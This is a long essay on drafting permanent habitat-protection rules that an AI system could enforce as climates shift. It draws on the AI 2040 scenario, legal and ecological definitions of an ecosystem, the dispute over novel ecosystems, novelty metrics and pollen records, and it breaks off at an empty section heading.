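# Defining Protected Ecosystems for Machine Enforcement in a Changing Climate

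## What a permanent habitat rule has to specify

A protected ecosystem is a part of the living world, such as a national park or marine reserve, that a law, treaty or other binding rule shields from damaging use. These rules usually rest on a map, a list of species, or a description of the place at some earlier date. Climate change makes all of these out of date, because species move and the communities they form break up. So far people have mostly coped by reinterpreting or amending the rules. This is harder if a rule has no end date and is applied by an enforcing AI, meaning an AI system that applies a nature-protection rule with little or no human discretion case by case. Such a system needs a definition that will still identify something worth protecting several centuries from now.

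### The preserves in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a six-author scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, contains a rule of roughly this kind. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and nobody builds a superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not an expected outcome, but the effects it depicts are predictions of what would follow if the plan were adopted.

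One of those effects is a new division of the Earth's surface by 2036. Industrial special economic zones hold giant strip mines and factories full of robots. Arcologies, tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature, house many of the people. Everything else, 99% of the world, becomes "historic and nature preserves". These include Yosemite and Paris, which look "basically the same as they did in 2025, or 1995 for that matter", apart from the extra tourists.

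*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, explains that governments confine AI-assisted growth to zones that all parties can monitor because they fear uncontrolled growth would start another arms race. On that account, the preserves are the land left over once governments agree where heavy industry may go, so the agreement protects them without anyone having to describe what lives there.

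*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asks of this passage what people would be conserving, in what order and for what purpose. It considers two ways the preserves might come about. If people simply leave for the arcologies as economic activity dries up elsewhere, buildings will rot and nobody will maintain the paths and animal populations of a park like Yosemite. The result would be a mass rewilding whose value is far from obvious. If governments instead negotiate the preserves place by place, somebody has to decide whose neighbourhood stays and whose becomes a warehouse. If the market decides, the richest communities will shape the landscape to match their own picture of the past. The reply doesn't expect AI to solve these problems, because much of the knowledge needed to look after such places is local and nobody has digitised it.

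The objection about upkeep is weaker than the one about purpose. A commenter under the post answered it with "more AI", which seems fair in a world with billions of capable machines, but more labour doesn't settle what the preserve is for. The same discussion lists several possible purposes: tourism, services such as clean air, the value of a thing's mere existence, and the value of keeping options open for later. A change that leaves one purpose intact can easily defeat another. A forest that swaps all its conifers for oaks may still clean the air well but lose the one bird that somebody wanted to keep in existence. Another comment suggests that people are deliberately vague about purpose, since the reasons overlap and a coalition for conservation needs all of its members.

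### Three questions and the terms they need

A permanent habitat rule has to specify what it protects, where, and what baseline to compare it with. Suppose a government sets up a reserve in 2030 on the north slope of a limestone mountain, between 1,200 and 1,700 metres. Fir and beech make up most of the forest, and a small owl nests in the old trunks. By 2130 the climate has warmed. Oaks have spread up from the valley, young firs grow only along the top boundary and above it, and the owls have followed the firs.

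A rule that protects "the ecosystem" leaves unclear what counts as damage and what the protected unit is. The standard legal definition, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of Terms*, is a "dynamic complex" of plants, animals and micro-organisms and their non-living surroundings, all "interacting as a functional unit". Something dynamic changes by definition, so change alone cannot count as damage. The definition also sets no scale. Under the Convention's *Ecosystem Approach*, a guidance text, an ecosystem can be a grain of soil, a pond, a forest or the entire biosphere, depending on the problem being addressed. On the mountain, the protected unit could be the fir stand, the whole slope or a single rotting trunk.

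The rule also has to specify where it applies. The treaty defines a protected area as "a geographically defined area" that is designated or regulated, and managed, to reach specific conservation objectives. Its boundary is easy to draw on a map, but the species inside may not stay there. The treaty defines a species' habitat as the place or type of site where it naturally occurs, and its range, the area where it lives, can move across a fixed boundary. The climate that made the site suitable may also shift outside the reserve.

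Even the total area of protected land depends on the definition used. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* puts current protection at 18.43% of the globe, against an international goal of 30% by 2030, and notes that many of the areas are very lightly managed and that some may contain industry. Cornwall (2026), in *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, reported that researchers had identified millions of acres that earlier counts of conservation land had missed, including sacred sites and protected watersheds. The total rose because more kinds of land were counted, not because anything had changed in those watersheds. With these areas included, the 2030 goal may be within reach, though with land in the wrong places.

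The third question is which baseline to use, meaning the past or reference condition against which an enforcer measures change. *AI 2040* offers both 2025 and 1995 in a single sentence and treats them as interchangeable. The choice may matter little for the streets of Paris, but thirty years is long enough for one severe fire to replace a conifer forest with shrubs. An enforcing AI given both dates would have no basis for deciding whether to keep the shrubs or clear them.

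Some terms also imply a baseline. "Alien species" is one, so a rule against alien species depends on a date even if the drafter didn't write one down. Tidal Influence Media's *BioGloss* (2010), a glossary of terms for the biodiversity treaty, defines an alien species by reference to the area where the species occurred historically. Nobody planted the oak on the mountain, which spread from the next valley, but no survey before 2030 had found it there. Whether it counts as alien therefore depends on the date the rule uses.

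The rule's other specifications depend on its purpose, because an enforcer uses it to choose between conflicting answers. But ideas about that purpose can change. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose guidelines on protected areas many governments use, defined such areas in 1994 by their dedication to "biological diversity". In 2008, after a consultation and an international meeting in Spain, it replaced that phrase with "the long-term conservation of nature". Specialists had good reasons to revise this central term of their field, but a permanent rule written in 1994 would still use the older wording.

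### Why the wording weighs more when a machine enforces it

On the invented mountain, a human warden in 2130 would probably cope. She would see that the firs had moved, monitor the ground above the boundary, and call someone before allowing a contractor to work on either side of it. If the matter reached a court, the judge would have further tools. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones in American law. Under the absurdity doctrine, judges may set a provision aside when applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. Precedent holds later judges to earlier readings, and higher courts review them. Agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, and legislatures amend laws that have stopped working.

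These repairs allow lawmakers to write loosely. As He and colleagues point out, vague drafting helps a bill pass because each side can read its own meaning into the text, and it leaves room to adapt when circumstances change. The forum commenter's remark about conservation coalitions describes the same trade-off. How well vague drafting works depends on the institutions that catch misreadings later. He and colleagues find few equivalents in the usual way of training AI systems on written principles, where a model judges answers against a list of rules and is trained on its own judgments.

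Programmers who turn a rule into conventional software have to settle its ambiguities early. Robohub reported on an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti in which 52 programmers had to automate the enforcement of speed limits. A speed limit is about the simplest rule there is, because it only compares two numbers. The programmers still had to make choices that nobody had expected, and a rule such as "Do not degrade the fir forest" doesn't even contain a number.

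An enforcing AI is unlikely to go only by the letter of a rule. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports a series of experiments, involving thirteen language models in all, on whether models can tell a rule's letter from its purpose. In one, 115 people and four models read short stories about simple rules, including a ban on shooting wild animals and a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to keep out unruly pets. A blind man's well-trained guide dog breaks the letter of the restaurant's rule but not its purpose, while a badly behaved monkey defeats the purpose without breaking the letter. Both letter and purpose influenced the models' verdicts, much as they influenced people's. This also held for stories written after the models' training had ended, so the models were not just repeating published answers.

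That is good evidence against the old image of a machine that follows orders to the letter. It applies only partly to habitat rules, because each story stated the rule's purpose, and a model can weigh a purpose it is given. *AI 2040* gives no purpose for its preserves beyond a general sense that they are good for people, so a model would have to guess.

Other results suggest that the guesses would diverge. He et al. took 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic, an AI company, publishes for its Claude models, and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85%. Stronger models have since replaced those five, so the exact rates may no longer hold, but the pattern makes sense because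 the rule about humanity's benefit leaves nearly everything to the reader's interpretation. Telling the models how to interpret the rules, for instance narrowly or by purpose, generally reduced the disagreement, though by different amounts for different rules. Without such guidance, the models tended to read the rules broadly. In a nature rule, this could mean too much protection as easily as too little. For example, a ban on "harm" to the forest could be read to cover footpaths.

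Interpreting single words is another weak point. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared language models with people on questions about the ordinary meaning of legal wording, such as whether an object falls under a term in a statute. The models matched human answers moderately at best. Whether an oak wood with scattered firs is still "fir forest" is the same kind of question.

In the rule experiment by Nunes and colleagues, the answers of two of the four models varied only about half as much as people's did, even after the researchers adjusted the models' settings to increase variety. Consistency is usually a virtue in law, but it becomes a risk when a rule is out of date. One model running in a thousand reserves will tend to make the same mistake in all of them at once, whereas a thousand wardens would misread the rule in slightly different ways and some would report the problem. The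 treaty's own guidance calls for adaptive management, with elements of "learning-by-doing", because ecosystems respond late and in jumps. A permanent rule enforced by a machine therefore has to include, from the start, a way to revise it in light of experience, or else name somebody who can correct it.

### Seven candidate definitions

On the mountain in 2130, the enforcing AI receives two applications. One company wants to cut the oaks inside the reserve, and another wants to build a hotel just above the top boundary, where the young firs now grow. Whether the AI should approve either one depends on which definition the drafters chose a century earlier.

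- A boundary definition protects whatever lies inside fixed coordinates. The AI refuses the felling, although the oaks are newcomers, and has no ground for refusing the hotel.
- A species-list definition protects named species or communities and the places they occupy. With fir, beech and the owl on the list, protection climbs the slope with them and stops the hotel, while a pure oak stand inside the old boundary loses its cover.
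- A baseline definition protects resemblance to a stated past or reference condition, here the survey of 2030. Felling the oaks becomes welcome and perhaps compulsory, and so does replanting fir on ground that has grown too warm for it.
- A collapse definition protects an ecosystem type from crossing measured thresholds beyond which it counts as lost. If the threshold is a canopy with one fifth fir and beech, the AI tolerates the oaks until that point and blocks whatever would push the forest past it.
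- A physical-setting definition protects a range of rocks, soils, slopes and waters, whatever species live there. Felling matters if it strips the soil. A hotel's foundations and drains matter a good deal more, provided that the protected range of settings reaches that far uphill.
- A process definition protects freedom from human interference, whatever state results. The oaks stay, and if beetles kill the last beeches, that stands too. The awkward point is that the oaks came because people had warmed the climate, and the drafters must decide whether that was interference.
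- Delegated judgment leaves hard cases to an interpreter who knows the rule's purpose, in place of a complete written definition. A court could fill that role, or a board of ecologists, or the AI itself. Both applications then depend on who is interpreting and on whether anyone recorded the purpose in 2030.

Actual rules often combine several of these. The treaty defines a protected area by its boundary and objectives, and the objectives may well name species. A human manager can apply such a rule for decades without ranking its parts, but an AI enforcing it will need a ranking as soon as the firs cross the boundary.

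Very little has been written on which of these definitions a machine could apply for centuries. The reply to *AI 2040* touches on the question but doesn't answer it. The evidence has to come from related work by ecologists who have measured how communities change and move, courts and agencies that have had to apply old protections to places that have since changed, and AI theorists, some of whom argue that an advanced system could preserve a goal for very long periods.

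## Theory: when a changed ecosystem still counts as the same one

By 2130, oaks cover much of the invented mountain slope that held fir and beech a century earlier. One ecologist might call this a changed fir forest, while another might say that an oak forest has replaced it. A boundary definition works without settling this disagreement, but a collapse definition requires someone to say where one type of ecosystem turns into another. A baseline definition requires at least a way to measure how much the slope has changed since the 2030 survey.

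Ecologists have disagreed for more than a century about when a changed ecosystem still counts as the same one. The argument began with the seemingly simpler question of what kind of thing a plant community is.

### Organism, coincidence or system

The American botanist Frederic Clements, who published his main work on the subject in 1916, thought of a plant community as something like a growing organism. Herbs colonise bare ground, shrubs and then trees follow, and the sequence ends in a mature community that suits the regional climate. If he was right, a burnt fir forest full of willowherb is the same forest at a young stage, much as a child and the later adult are one person. The comparison works well for fire but poorly for warming, because a new climate changes the mature community towards which the forest is supposed to grow.

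Henry Gleason, another American botanist, rejected the comparison. According to Newman's *Communities and Ecosystems*, a handbook chapter on the philosophy of ecology, Gleason held in 1926 that communities are coincidental groupings of populations, and that each species is present because it has adapted to local conditions. He moderated this position somewhat in 1939. On his view, only individual trees have died on the mountain. The firs' range shifted uphill with the cool air, the oaks' range shifted with the warmth, and "fir and beech forest" was a name for the place where the fir and beech ranges happened to overlap in 2030.

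*The Legend of Order and Chaos* (2011), a chapter in a philosophical handbook, describes how plant ecologists argued from the 1910s to the 1950s over how to define their basic units, and then over whether the units were legitimate at all.

One way to test the two views is to walk along a gradient, say from wet ground to dry, and record how abundant each species is. Communities have edges if several species become common together and then decline together as another group replaces them, but not if every species peaks at its own point. Both patterns occur, but most ecologists now think that communities usually blend into one another. Newman quotes a 1999 review by Looijen and van Andel, who thought the boundary problem was probably the most notorious in community ecology and reported that most of their colleagues treated communities as more or less arbitrary units.

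Gleason therefore seems to have been mostly right about boundaries, but species in the same place can still depend on each other. The owl on the mountain, for example, nests in old trunks and would leave if a contractor removed them. Ecologists disagree about whether species must depend on each other in this way to form a community, or whether living in the same place is enough. In either case, a rule that lists the owl but not the trunks will fail to protect the owl.

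The British botanist Arthur Tansley coined the word "ecosystem" in 1935. According to Jax (2004), in *Haben Ökosysteme eine Eigenart?* ("Do ecosystems have a distinctive character?"), Tansley wanted to rid ecology of organism-like wholes, which he considered unscientific. His ecosystem consists of the organisms in an area and all the physical factors around them, which together form one system in the physicist's sense. Soil, water and climate are therefore parts of the ecosystem, so a slope that warms is already a changed ecosystem before any new plants grow on it.

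Tansley also wrote that scientists "isolate systems mentally for the purpose of study", whether the system is a planet, a plant community or an atom. Yet in the same paper he called ecosystems the basic units of nature, so he may have seen them as both natural units and mental constructs. Later textbooks mostly dropped the claim that ecosystems are natural units. Newman reports that Palmer and White reviewed 26 textbook definitions in the mid-1990s and found one that required an organised whole. Thirteen mentioned interaction without requiring sharp edges or tight integration, and the other twelve were purely operational, meaning they specified what to study without claiming it was a natural unit.

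If an ecologist draws an ecosystem's boundary for one purpose, someone with another purpose may draw it differently. Jax denies that this makes ecosystems arbitrary inventions, since a definition has to fit what is on the ground and some definitions fit much better than others. Newman adds that researchers work well without settling the matter. He thinks problems start in applied work, for instance when a developer argues that her property lies outside the protected ecosystem. The company that wants to build a hotel above the reserve could make the same argument.

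### The parts and relations that a definition counts

Kurt Jax, Clive Jones and Steward Pickett set out a procedure for judging whether a changed ecosystem is still the same one in *The Self-Identity of Ecological Units*, a 1998 paper in the journal *Oikos*. *The Self-Identity of Ecological and Social-Ecological Systems*, the Ecological Society of America's 2009 notice for a workshop that Jax helped to organise, explains the idea. The user first writes down the system's essential characteristics without ambiguity. Nobody can judge whether the system is still the same until this statement exists, because it serves as the baseline.

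Jax (2006), in *Ecological Units: Definitions and Application*, found that existing concepts differ on at least four criteria. Each of them leaves the drafters of the mountain reserve with a choice:

- They can define the forest statistically, by species that tend to occur together, or by a network of interactions such as the one between owl and trunk.
- They can draw its boundary from topography, such as a contour line, or from a process, such as the area that drains into one stream.
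- They can require close relationships among the parts or accept loose ones.
- They can regard the forest as a real entity that a surveyor discovers, or as an abstraction that an observer makes.

The criteria vary independently, so the possible definitions don't sort into a few distinct types. The consequences of each definition are easier to see if one keeps the events on the mountain fixed and varies only what the drafters treated as essential.

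| Essential characteristics written down in 2030 | Is the forest still the same ecosystem in 2130? |
|---|---|
| Tree cover that produces a certain amount of wood and holds water on the slope | Yes, if the oaks do this about as well |
| Fir and beech as the dominant trees of the reserve | No, apart from a strip along the top |
| Every species in the original survey | No, and it probably ended early, with the loss of some rare beetle |
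| Firs with owls living among them, wherever they grow | Yes, but mostly above the boundary |

Jax contrasts defining an ecosystem as a set of flows and roles with defining it as a set of particular species. Under the first definition, one tree species can replace another as long as production or the water cycle continues, while under the second the same replacement counts as a serious change or even as destruction. In practice, he adds, conservationists often use a third standard, how the vegetation looks. Few people would declare a beech forest destroyed because some herbs or insects had vanished, but most would if the beeches disappeared, even if every other species remained. Jax expects that replacing the silver firs of the Bavarian Forest with North American hemlocks would upset hardly anyone, because the two trees have the same growth form. He offers no survey to support this, and botanists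 at least would surely object, but the heated argument over beetle-killed trees in that national park suggests that appearance matters a lot.

People can slide between these meanings without noticing. Yellowstone National Park brought back wolves in 1995, and one official study recommended the move because the wolf's niche was vacant. That is an argument about roles, and any large predator could have filled this one. But in the same sentence, the study also referred to restoring a "native predator", which is an argument about history. Jax describes a similar episode with brucellosis, a disease of the park's bison that Montana's farmers feared would spread to their cattle. Park managers were relieved to learn that the microbe was not native, because they could then fight it instead of having to defend it. Under a strictly functional definition, its origin would not have mattered. An enforcing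 AI told only to protect "the Yellowstone ecosystem" could find support for either reading in the park's documents.

Philosophers distinguish a thing's essential properties, which it cannot lose without becoming something else, from its accidental properties, which it can lose and remain what it was. Newman applies the distinction to a Californian grassland with 24 plant species. He suggests that probably only the four or five most common species are essential, though two scarcer legumes may be as well because they fix nitrogen that other plants use. The dozen or so rarest could come and go as long as any newcomers stayed rare too. He compares the gradual loss of defining features to going bald, where the start and end are plainly different but nobody can say which lost hair makes the difference.

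This is a sensible account of what makes the grassland the same grassland over time, but it fits badly with much of conservation, which often aims to protect rare species. The owl makes up a tiny fraction of the life on the slope, so by the standard of abundance, the reserve could lose every owl and remain the same ecosystem. If the drafters want to protect the owl, they would have to name it separately, because a definition based on the ecosystem's identity will not cover it.

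Location also affects whether an ecosystem counts as the same one. Newman points out that two lakes with identical fish contain two communities of fish, since they are in different places. He separates a type, such as grassland in general, from a token, such as one particular grassland in Ontario. If fir, beech and owl re-form their old association 300 metres higher up, the new forest is the same type but arguably a different token, so the outcome would satisfy a rule that protects the type but not one that protects the particular forest.

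Jax's *Can we define ecosystems?* (2007) warns that ecologists often mix the criteria that define an ecosystem with descriptions of it, and then draw false conclusions about a particular forest. The survey of 2030 might record that the fir forest is dominated by two trees, grows on damp soil and shelters owls. If only the dominance of the trees was meant as a criterion, a machine reading the text in 2130 could wrongly infer from a patch of dry soil that the forest had gone, or from the surviving firs that the soil must still be damp. The drafters can easily prevent this by marking which sentences define the protected unit.

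Scientists can't settle the choice of definition as a purely factual matter. Davis (2024), in a doctoral thesis in philosophy, argues that measures of ecosystem health and degradation depend on value judgements about which class of ecosystems to use for comparison and under what conditions an ecosystem remains the same one. Davis also argues that "naturalness" has radically different implications for people who value fidelity to history and people who value leaving nature alone. Valuing fidelity to history leads to a baseline definition, while valuing leaving nature alone leads to a process definition.

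### The dispute over novel ecosystems

In 2006 Richard Hobbs and colleagues proposed the category "novel ecosystems" for ecosystems that people have changed so much that managers should stop trying to restore the old ones. Chapin and Starfield had used the term in 1997 in a study of arctic Alaska. *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept* (Murcia, Aronson and colleagues, 2014) traces how the definition then changed from paper to paper. The 2013 version has three conditions: the ecosystem differs from those that prevailed historically, human influence caused the difference, and the ecosystem tends to organise itself and keep its novelty without further human involvement. Hobbs and his co-authors also described "hybrid" ecosystems, which lie between the historical and the novel ones.

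The case for the category is practical. Money and labour for restoration are limited, and climate change and introduced species reach everywhere. A manager who insists on restoring the past may use up both money and labour on an ecosystem that can't be restored, and might do better to steer it towards a desirable state or away from a bad one. The oak-covered slope seems a fair candidate for the category, if warming counts as human influence.

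Murcia and colleagues disputed nearly every part of this. They first challenged the claim that novel ecosystems are becoming the norm, which rested on coarse global maps of human disturbance. At a finer scale, they saw much land that was intact or recovering, including a net gain of almost 17,000 square kilometres of forest in Colombia between 2000 and 2010. Their objection to the maps is fair, because a nearby road doesn't prove that a forest has changed its character. The Colombian figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because forest cover can grow while its mix of trees changes. They also cite a modelling study in which 75–83% of the biomes in the tropical Andes would stay the same under climate change. But a biome is a very broad class of vegetation, and the slope on the invented mountain could lose every fir and still be "temperate forest".

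Murcia and colleagues object mainly to the concept's assumption that a novel ecosystem has crossed a threshold from which it cannot return. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such a threshold. Hobbs and colleagues had themselves conceded in 2009 that the distinction between novel and historical ecosystems was "somewhat arbitrary". Detecting a threshold takes long records that cover the ecosystem's normal variation, and few places have them. Even when a threshold is real, crossing it may be reversible, since restorers have brought some ecosystems back across.

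Substantial evidence supports that last point. A combined analysis of 89 restoration projects found that restored sites recovered, on average, 80–86% of the biodiversity and ecosystem services of comparable undamaged sites. An analysis of 621 restored and created wetlands found average recovery of 75% after 50 to 100 years. In south-western Australia, the mining company Alcoa digs up about 600 hectares of jarrah forest, a species-rich eucalypt woodland, each year. It used to stabilise the ground with foreign pines. After decades of research, it now brings back almost all the native plants, although the animals recover less fully.

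These results refute the general claim that severe damage is permanent, but they don't show that every ecosystem can return. People presumably chose those sites for restoration partly because success seemed likely, and an average recovery of 75% leaves a quarter unrecovered after as much as a century. Mining also differs from a warmer climate because the cause of the damage is gone once the digging stops. A contractor who replants fir on the lower slope in 2130 is planting it into the heat that removed it. Murcia and colleagues allow for some change, because they want to restore an ecosystem's historical trajectory and then let it keep responding to its surroundings. That aim is reasonable, but an enforcer would have to estimate where the trajectory would have led without people, which no survey records.

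Another of their examples can support both sides. In 1992 workers began to clear European beachgrass and ice-plant from 11 hectares of dunes at Humboldt Bay in California, mostly by hand. They eliminated both plants in five years, the native vegetation spread, and the dunes began to move naturally again, so restoration was feasible. But the two plants keep arriving from the surrounding land, and crews have to remove them every year. If the crews stopped, the beachgrass would presumably return, which is close to what Hobbs and colleagues mean by novelty that maintains itself. The dunes have "returned" only if the definition allows a state that needs permanent weeding.

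Murcia and colleagues doubt that novel ecosystems can maintain themselves. The forces that produced a novel ecosystem will probably keep changing it, so any novel state should be temporary. This seems right for a warming mountain, where the oaks of 2130 may be replaced by 2200. The argument weakens the definition by Hobbs and colleagues, but it doesn't provide a way to restore the firs.

The most useful distinction in their critique is between ecological thresholds and social ones. They say that cost and a lack of political will to pay often stop restoration projects, and that people then describe an expensive job as an impossible one. This is a serious problem for a long-lived rule, because an ecosystem that is "beyond practical return" for volunteers digging out beachgrass by hand may not be in a world with the machine labour of *AI 2040*. A rule that ended protection once restoration became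 impractical could release an ecosystem in 2040 that would have been cheap to restore in 2060.

They also fear that the label will become a "license to trash", because a company could call a site novel to speed up a permit or avoid paying for restoration. They give no case of a permit won that way. The risk of abuse is a weak argument against the science, since an accurate classification can still be abused, but it is much more useful as advice to drafters. If protection ends when a forest becomes novel, anyone who wants to fell the trees gains by damaging the forest until it qualifies. Drafters can remove this incentive by keeping the classification separate from its legal consequences, for instance by making whoever caused the damage liable regardless of what the ecosystem has become.

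Hobbs, Higgs and Harris replied in the same journal later in 2014, in *Novel ecosystems: Concept or inconvenient reality?* As the title indicates, they held that altered ecosystems are a fact managers have to deal with. That is hard to deny, even without proof of a threshold. But the reply offers no such proof, and their definition had depended on persistence, so it defends paying attention to altered ecosystems better than it defends a category with a legal boundary. Hobbs and his co-authors had already said in 2013 that the idea was not a reason to give up, that it left room for traditional restoration, and that novelty was not good in itself. Their critics welcomed these caveats but thought that earlier papers had encouraged the opposite reading. Several of the critics answered again in 2014, under a title that compared novel-ecosystem labels to paving on the road to confusion.

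Ecologists now use the term widely, but the idea of irreversible thresholds has less support. Staples, Blois and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Measuring Ecological Novelty* (2025), note that such thresholds are not readily apparent in natural systems, and cite a 2020 analysis that looked for them in data on responses to global change. Thresholds may still exist that noisy data doesn't reveal, but an enforcing AI couldn't look up the one for a fir forest. Risk assessors do set numerical thresholds for collapse, but they have to choose them by other means.

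### Novelty as a number

Staples and colleagues avoid the dispute by measuring only difference. In their framework, novelty is a property of an ecosystem at a given time, whatever its cause, human or not. The change may be reversible, and a high value is neither good nor bad. Land that a farmer has just cleared may be worth less to a conservationist and more to the farmer, but its novelty is the same for both.

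The calculation needs a target, which is the ecosystem under examination, and a reference set of one or more others. It also needs a list of dimensions to compare, such as the share of each tree species, and a way of measuring the difference between two ecosystems on those dimensions. Novelty is then a summary of the differences between the target and the members of the reference set. The framework allows several summaries. A common one, which Staples and colleagues use in their own case study, is the smallest difference:

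Novelty of target *t* = the minimum of *d*(*t*, *r*) over all members *r* of the reference set

They use the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity, a standard index in ecology, as *d*. It adds up the absolute differences in each species' abundance between two sites and divides by the total abundance at both. The result runs from 0 for identical mixtures to 1 for sites with no species in common.

If a forest with 60% oak, 30% beech and 10% pine changes over a century to 20% oak, 30% beech and 50% pine, oak falls by 40 points and pine rises by 40. These differences add up to 80 and the two sets of percentages add up to 200, so the forest differs from its own past by 80/200, or 0.40. Another site in the region has 25% oak, 25% beech and 50% pine. The changed forest differs from that site by 5 points in oak and 5 in beech, which gives 10/200, or 0.05.

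The same forest can pass or fail depending on what it is compared with and how the scores are combined. Suppose the rule calls a forest novel if it scores above 0.20. This forest scores 0.40 against its own past, which makes it novel, but only 0.05 against its neighbour, which does not. If the reference set contains both, the forest passes when the rule uses the minimum score (0.05) and fails when it uses the average (0.225).

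The cutoff of 0.20 is just as open to choice. Researchers have used fixed values, quantiles of the scores across many sites, and probabilities from statistical models. Staples and colleagues define a threshold as a boundary that separates measurements, and they point out that people can learn from the measurements without one. An AI that has to grant or refuse a permit probably does need a threshold, and the drafters will have to supply it.

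The choice of dimensions can hide a change altogether. Oak and beech belong to the same plant family. If a forest goes from 60% oak and 30% beech to 30% oak and 60% beech, with pine steady at 10%, the dissimilarity is 0.30 when the analyst counts each kind of tree separately, but zero when the analyst counts families, because oak and beech's shared family makes up 90% of the forest both times.

To see how much these choices matter in real data, Staples and colleagues took 99 pollen series from lake sediments in four states of the American Midwest. Pollen settles on a lake bed year after year, so a core of mud holds a rough record of the surrounding plants. The researchers averaged each series over two windows, 1000–1500 and 1500–2000, and used the shares of the twenty most abundant plant families. They then calculated novelty in four ways, with the same formula and the same pollen, and varied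 only the target and the reference set:

- each past sample against all the modern ones;
- each modern sample against all the past ones;
- each past sample against the other past samples;
- each modern sample against the other modern samples.

All four measures shared 47.59% of the variation in the scores, so sites with high novelty on one tended to have it on the others. The remaining 52.41% of the variation came from the arrangement of targets and reference sets. The researchers set no cutoff for novelty, so this figure doesn't show how many sites would change from "novel" to "not novel". Most scores were low, and few exceeded 0.2, partly because the 500-year windows average an abrupt recent change with several centuries of earlier vegetation.

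One grass-dominated site shows the problem more plainly. It had hardly changed over time, scoring only 0.05 in both comparisons, but it was unlike other sites of the same period, scoring 0.14 against them in the earlier window and 0.15 in the later one. Even that difference may be an accident of sampling, since the site was geographically isolated and similar grasslands could be missing from the data. Counting plants by genus instead of by family gave clearly different scores, though the two sets were correlated at about 0.59 to 0.73. Adding more plant groups tended to raise novelty by itself, because sites could then differ in more ways.

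When novelty is measured as a forest's smallest difference from any reference site, adding sites can lower it but never raise it. A company that wanted to show that the oak-covered slope was not novel would therefore search for more forests to compare it with, and one close match anywhere would be enough. The drafters could prevent this by fixing the reference set in advance, say to the region's forests as surveyed in 2030.

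If the reference set is updated as the region changes, a forest's novelty score no longer shows how much that forest has changed. If every forest in the region shifts from oak to pine together, none of them scores as novel, because each still resembles its neighbours, although the old forest type has vanished. If a single forest keeps its 60% oak, 30% beech and 10% pine while all the others change to 25, 25 and 50, that forest scores 0.40. An enforcing AI that treated high novelty as damage would then flag the last intact remnant. Conservation planners use much the same comparison, called complementarity, to find distinctive areas, and they would treat the same 0.40 as a reason to protect the remnant first.

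## Pollen, photographs and memory: which past serves as the baseline

A drafter who defines the reference forests by a 2030 survey most likely chose that year because funding for a survey was available then. Any earlier baseline requires older evidence. Researchers can look back tens of thousands of years using mud from lake beds, somewhat more than a century using photographs, and about eighty years using living memory. The further back they look, the harder it is to identify one state of a place as normal.

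### What lake mud records

To reconstruct a vanished forest, a researcher pushes a tube into the bed of a lake or bog and pulls out a column of mud with the oldest layers at the bottom. The researcher dates some layers by measuring the carbon-14 in dead leaves or seeds, which decays at a known rate, and estimates the ages of the layers in between. Chemicals then dissolve most of the mud but leave the pollen, which has very tough walls. Under a microscope, the researcher identifies and counts several hundred grains from each layer and calculates the share that came from each kind of plant.

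The shares of pollen in a sample differ from the shares of trees on the ground. Pines release huge amounts of pollen that can blow for many kilometres, while plants that rely on insects release much less. Analysts allow for this by comparing old samples with recent mud from lakes where they know the surrounding vegetation. Needles, seeds and other larger remains also help because they rarely travel far, and analysts can often use them to identify the species, whereas pollen usually lets them identify only the genus or family. Neither pollen nor these larger plant remains would show that the owl lived on the invented mountain.

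Some ancient pollen samples don't closely resemble any modern one. The vegetation they record is called a no-analogue community, a mix of species with no counterpart today. John Williams and Stephen Jackson reviewed such cases in *Novel climates, no-analog communities, and ecological surprises* (2007). In parts of eastern North America, between roughly 17,000 and 12,000 years ago, spruce grew alongside ash, elm and hornbeam in proportions found nowhere today. Williams and Jackson linked these mixes to climates that have also disappeared, in which summer and winter differed more than they do now.

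The tree species had reached and left these places separately, much as Gleason would have expected. Margaret Davis, who used pollen to map the spread of trees across the eastern United States, found that chestnut arrived in Connecticut only about 2,000 years ago, long after oak. The oak and chestnut forest that botanists knew there in 1900 was therefore only about that old. Over the next few decades, an imported fungus killed nearly all its large chestnuts.

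The same reshuffling happened almost everywhere. In *Past and future global transformation of terrestrial ecosystems under climate change*, Nolan, Overpeck and colleagues (2018) reviewed 594 published records of ancient vegetation. Specialists in each region compared plants from the last glacial period (21,000–14,000 years ago in this study) with those of the warmer period since. Where people had farmed for a long time, the specialists used evidence from before widespread clearance. They judged that the mix of plants had changed a lot at 72% of sites and moderately at another 26%. Structure, such as whether trees or grasses dominated, had changed a lot at 67% and moderately at 28%. Other specialists would no doubt have classified some sites differently, but the general result looks safe because only about 2% of sites had kept roughly the same plants.

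Nine sites in the American tropics have been tropical forest since the coldest part of the ice age, with almost no change in structure, although species composition changed moderately or a lot at most of them. A rule protecting "tropical forest" there could have stood for some 20,000 years without a breach, while a rule listing tree species would have failed long ago.

A mix of species that lasts 2,000 years would be durable enough for a rule meant to last three or four centuries, but the present warming may be too fast for a mix to last that long. The world warmed by about 4–7°C at the end of the ice age, and under a high-emission scenario it could warm by a similar amount in 100 to 150 years. Nolan and colleagues put the average rate of warming in that scenario at about 65 times the earlier rate. They also fitted a statistical model to past warming and vegetation change. Using it, they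 estimated that the chance of a large change in the mix of plants over most of the globe is below 45% with deep cuts in emissions and above 60% with very high emissions.

Those percentages come from changes that happened over thousands of years, so they are a better guide to where vegetation will end up than to how it will look in 2100. Nolan and colleagues expect plants to lag behind the climate, perhaps into the 22nd century or beyond, and many of the ecosystems that form in the meantime to be short-lived. Drafters who took their baseline from the middle of such a transition could be protecting a mix of plants that would soon break up anyway.

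### One valley in 1915, 1995 and 2025

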